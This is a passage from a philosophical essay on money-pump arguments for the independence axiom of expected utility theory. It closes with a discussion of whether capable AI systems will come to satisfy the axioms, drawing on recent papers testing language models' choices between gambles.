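She goes down, paying $10 to prevent herself from choosing X later. "Up, then Y" would have left her $10 richer whatever happened. A short-sighted agent would go up, change her mind and take X, and would pay nothing, so foresight leads to the payment here.

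Rabinowicz replies that a plan that does better in every case is relevant only if the agent could have carried it out. She has no reason to regret passing over "up, then Y", because she would not have completed it. He adds that it is a prejudice to think that information and freedom of choice can never harm a reasonable person. Both harm her in this tree, since she would choose Y and keep her $10 if she had to choose between X and Y before learning whether E had occurred.

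### Paying for what she already has

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, has the same structure. The agent already holds YpZ. An exploiter offers to exchange it for the same gamble minus a small sum. If she refuses and E occurs, he will offer her X in exchange for Y. She knows this in advance and foresees that she would accept X, so refusing the first offer would get her only XpZ. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays for a gamble she could have kept by refusing both.

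The argument has three main premises:

- **Backward induction:** the argument needs only a weak form of this, because accepting the first offer ends the tree.
- **Continuity of preference:** every strict preference survives a small enough loss. (This differs from the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.)
- **Unexploitability:** a rational agent who knows the whole tree does not pay for something she could have kept by turning down every offer.

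Rabinowicz's own example relies on backward induction and a small loss that doesn't change the agent's preference, so he and Gustafsson agree about what she will do. They disagree about unexploitability, specifically about what she "could have kept". In his earlier paper, Gustafsson calls a plan available if the agent can follow it intentionally. She can refuse both offers, so refusing both is an available plan. For Rabinowicz, a plan is feasible only if she can expect to complete it, and she can't expect to refuse X.

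Gustafsson answers a similar objection in his discussion of circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He agrees that her first choice seems rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, which are why she cannot rely on herself to keep what she has. He could give the same answer here, since only the agent's own preference for X stops her from keeping YpZ.

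Rabinowicz had once argued that foresight protects agents with circular preferences, but in 1997 he found a money pump that works against them if the exploiter is persistent. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, he still denies that being exploitable is enough to make preferences irrational. He suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement that applies to each choice, not to the whole series.

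We can see the appeal of this view by imagining that two people make the two choices in Rabinowicz's tree. One has the agent's preferences at the start, and the other has her preferences after E has occurred. Both would rather have "up, then Y" than "down", because Y is better than Y less $10. The first still chooses "down", because the second would take X if given the chance. Neither has made a mistake, and we would not call either irrational. But in the real tree, one person makes both choices and her preferences never change. A defender of Gustafsson could say that a rational person's preferences should not set her against herself in this way.

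### Pumps for the other violations

The Independence Money Pump requires a strict reversal, so it does not apply directly to an agent who finds Y and its cash equivalent $Y equally good but prefers YpZ to $YpZ. But we can again turn the violation into a strict reversal by making one option slightly worse.

Let Y⁻ be the gamble Y less one dollar. She was indifferent between Y and $Y, so she prefers $Y to Y⁻. But one dollar is too little to change her preference for a 10% chance of $5M over an 11% chance of about $650,000, so she still prefers Y⁻pZ to $YpZ. Suppose she holds Y⁻pZ and knows that an exploiter will offer her $Y for Y⁻ if E occurs. She foresees that she would accept, so she pays another dollar at the start for a version of Y⁻pZ without the later offer.

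Her options are no longer tied, so she would take $Y whether she normally keeps to her plans or picks at random between equally good options. None of Rabinowicz's ways of treating ties can therefore block the pump. The pump produces a sure loss without relying on equally good options. Seidenfeld's objection does rely on them, though it doesn't require a sure loss.

As before, the step relies on transitivity and on the premise that worsening one possible result of a gamble makes the gamble worse. Gustafsson also assumes completeness to defend the whole axiom, because an agent might otherwise violate it by not ranking two gambles.

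The premise about gambles is a form of stochastic dominance and a special case of independence, so Gustafsson's argument could seem to beg the question. But the premise only compares an option with a worse version of itself, and Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

He has another pump for people who make the typical choices among Allais's four gambles, however they rank X and Y. Suppose a fair coin decides which gamble the agent holds. On heads she gets gamble 3, an 11% chance of $1M. On tails she gets gamble 2, with an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to replace gamble 3 with gamble 4, or gamble 2 with gamble 1, for $2. She would accept either offer.

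Before the toss, however, she has a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the two exchanges. She would therefore rather pay $1 at the start to avoid the offers than pay $2 later, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing. This pump requires an even weaker dominance premise, that she prefers a gamble to the same gamble with every result made worse.

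### Keeping to the plan

A resolute agent avoids all these losses. In Rabinowicz's tree, she goes up, takes Y if E occurs, and keeps her $10. The economist Mark Machina, like McClennen, rejects separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach.

Machina gives the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. When the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she had no such preference before. Her preference seems to depend on a result that is no longer possible. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. If so, her preferences can be explained without looking back at the rest of the decision tree.

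An agent who followed Rabinowicz's "wise choice" would presumably ask, in his tree, whether she could bring herself to prefer Y once E had occurred. If so, "up, then Y" would be feasible and she would go up. Otherwise, she would go down and pay the $10.

Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. His main argument is a dilemma. If the agent still prefers X after E has occurred but takes Y because she planned to, she acts against her all-things-considered preference. Gustafsson regards this as irrational, even though the plan served her ends when she made it. If she instead comes to prefer Y, she avoids the loss only by giving up one of her original preferences, and Gustafsson concludes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".

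He adds that she could change her preferences at the start, so the tree should include that option. We could then make it expensive enough that she would not choose it, and she would be back in the original pump. He also sees no reason for her to keep to a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it have gone. Rabinowicz's suggestion for ties, that she keep to a plan only when she has no preference for leaving it, does not help here because she prefers X.

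The second half of the dilemma may be less damaging to wise choice than it looks. A wise agent need only change her preference between X and Y where her plan requires it. She could still take the sure million in an ordinary choice between them and still prefer YpZ to XpZ, so she would still violate independence in single choices. Gustafsson could answer that preferences an agent has to suspend to avoid a loss are not rational. Rabinowicz does not think rationality requires resoluteness, so on his view an agent who cannot adapt her preferences need not be irrational.

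### Many small risks

Resolute choice raises a further problem for anyone who gives up independence to allow for risk aversion. Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that a resolute agent who follows Buchak's theory will behave approximately like an expected utility maximiser.

Her example comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. He offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a series of a hundred such bets. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of a loss. Samuelson showed that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the series.

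Buchak's theory allows both of the colleague's choices. Suppose that each dollar is worth the same to him and that the risk function is again r(p) = p². A single bet is worth −100 + (1/2)² × 300 = −25, so he refuses it. A hundred bets together are worth about $4,005, and he would accept any series of three or more.

But people face risky choices throughout their lives. If the colleague expects many more bets like this one, and he is resolute, he should choose the best plan for all of them and carry it out. That plan is to accept each bet, as someone who maximised expected money would. He can go on refusing single bets only if he considers each one in isolation or does not keep to his plans. Thoma argues that if the theory permits this, its recommendations depend too much on how he happens to frame his decisions.

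Her argument is strongest for small, similar risks that recur often. A person's other gambles may not balance out a single choice with a million dollars at stake, so a resolute person may still have the Allais preferences.

### The argument about capable AI

Some writers on AI have used money pumps to predict how very capable systems will behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his reconstruction, an agent who violates any axiom of expected utility theory is open to exploitation, and exploitable systems are less competent. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, so these systems will satisfy the axioms. They will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility, whether or not they calculate it.

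Bales rejects the argument because there is no money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a risk, no matter how small, but she would not be certain to end up worse off. But he accepts that there are money pumps for independence, so his objection does not affect that part of the argument.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) criticises the common claim that mathematical theorems establish the conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are about exploitation, but they rest on assumptions that may be false. Thornley also distinguishes the philosopher's conclusion that rationality requires an axiom from the AI safety conclusion that advanced systems will satisfy it.

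Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent with no preference either way between some options can avoid every money pump for completeness by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This policy never requires her to act against her preferences. It doesn't seem to protect an agent with a strict reversal in the same way, since she must act against her preference for X to keep YpZ. Thornley says that Gustafsson's other pumps all assume completeness, but Gustafsson does not list it among the premises of the Independence Money Pump.

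Kendiukhov, in *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), argues that we should give up expected utility theory for both humans and AI systems, and that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable. He first said that both sophisticated and resolute choice prevent this exploitation. Thornley objected in a comment that sophisticated agents sometimes accept a plan that is worse in every case than another, which counts as a money pump on the usual definition. Kendiukhov conceded this and now relies on resolute choice.

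### Whether an AI system would satisfy independence

The argument about AI treats three claims as one: that violating independence is irrational, that it leads to losses in the situations a system will meet, and that training or self-modification would remove it. The dispute between Rabinowicz and Seidenfeld bears directly only on the first. Seidenfeld's objection, if correct, shows that a system that violates independence and plans ahead is incoherent, but not that it would lose anything. If Rabinowicz is right, such a system may be coherent, but his second tree shows that it could still lose money.

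That tree also suggests that a violation leads to a loss only if the system will later make a choice differently from how it now wants to, and can't settle that choice in advance for free. Gustafsson only needs such a situation to be possible, because he is arguing about rationality. Predictions about AI also require an estimate of how often systems will face one. Some systems may be able to avoid the loss by handing the later choice to a simple program that always takes Y, which is probably easier for software than for people.

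*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes some research evidence that current language models can be exploited with money pumps and with combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. But circular preferences are enough for a money pump, so this evidence does not show that violating independence in particular leads to losses.

The same paper reports findings on whether training would remove the violations. Researchers found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in language models, but far fewer when the models reasoned more before answering. Other work found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of models. The paper also proposes using violations of the axioms as a training signal, which developers could do without deciding what the model should value.

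These trends would support the prediction about AI if they continued, but independence is hard to test. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks a model to choose between two lotteries, then mixes both with a third and checks whether the preference reverses. A test that counts only reversals would miss violations at indifference, the kind Seidenfeld's objection uses. The researchers also told the models to maximise money, which leaves less room for the caution behind the Allais preferences. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that choices between pairs of gambles cannot settle which axiom an agent violates. The Allais pattern may show that an agent violates independence or, as Levi argued, that it lacks a complete ranking.

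Developers might also want their agents to be somewhat risk-averse, which is the subject of *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). Such agents can still satisfy independence, since an expected utility maximiser is averse to monetary risks if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last.

A system that changed itself to avoid exploitation might go on violating independence instead of becoming an expected utility maximiser. Kendiukhov quotes the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant, who objects that arguments for expected utility assume that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once she learns that they are not actual. The system might instead become "updateless", meaning that it continues to care about those worlds and chooses one policy for all possible worlds together. In Rabinowicz's tree, an updateless agent would take Y after E had occurred, because taking Y is part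 of the policy that looked best before the result was known.
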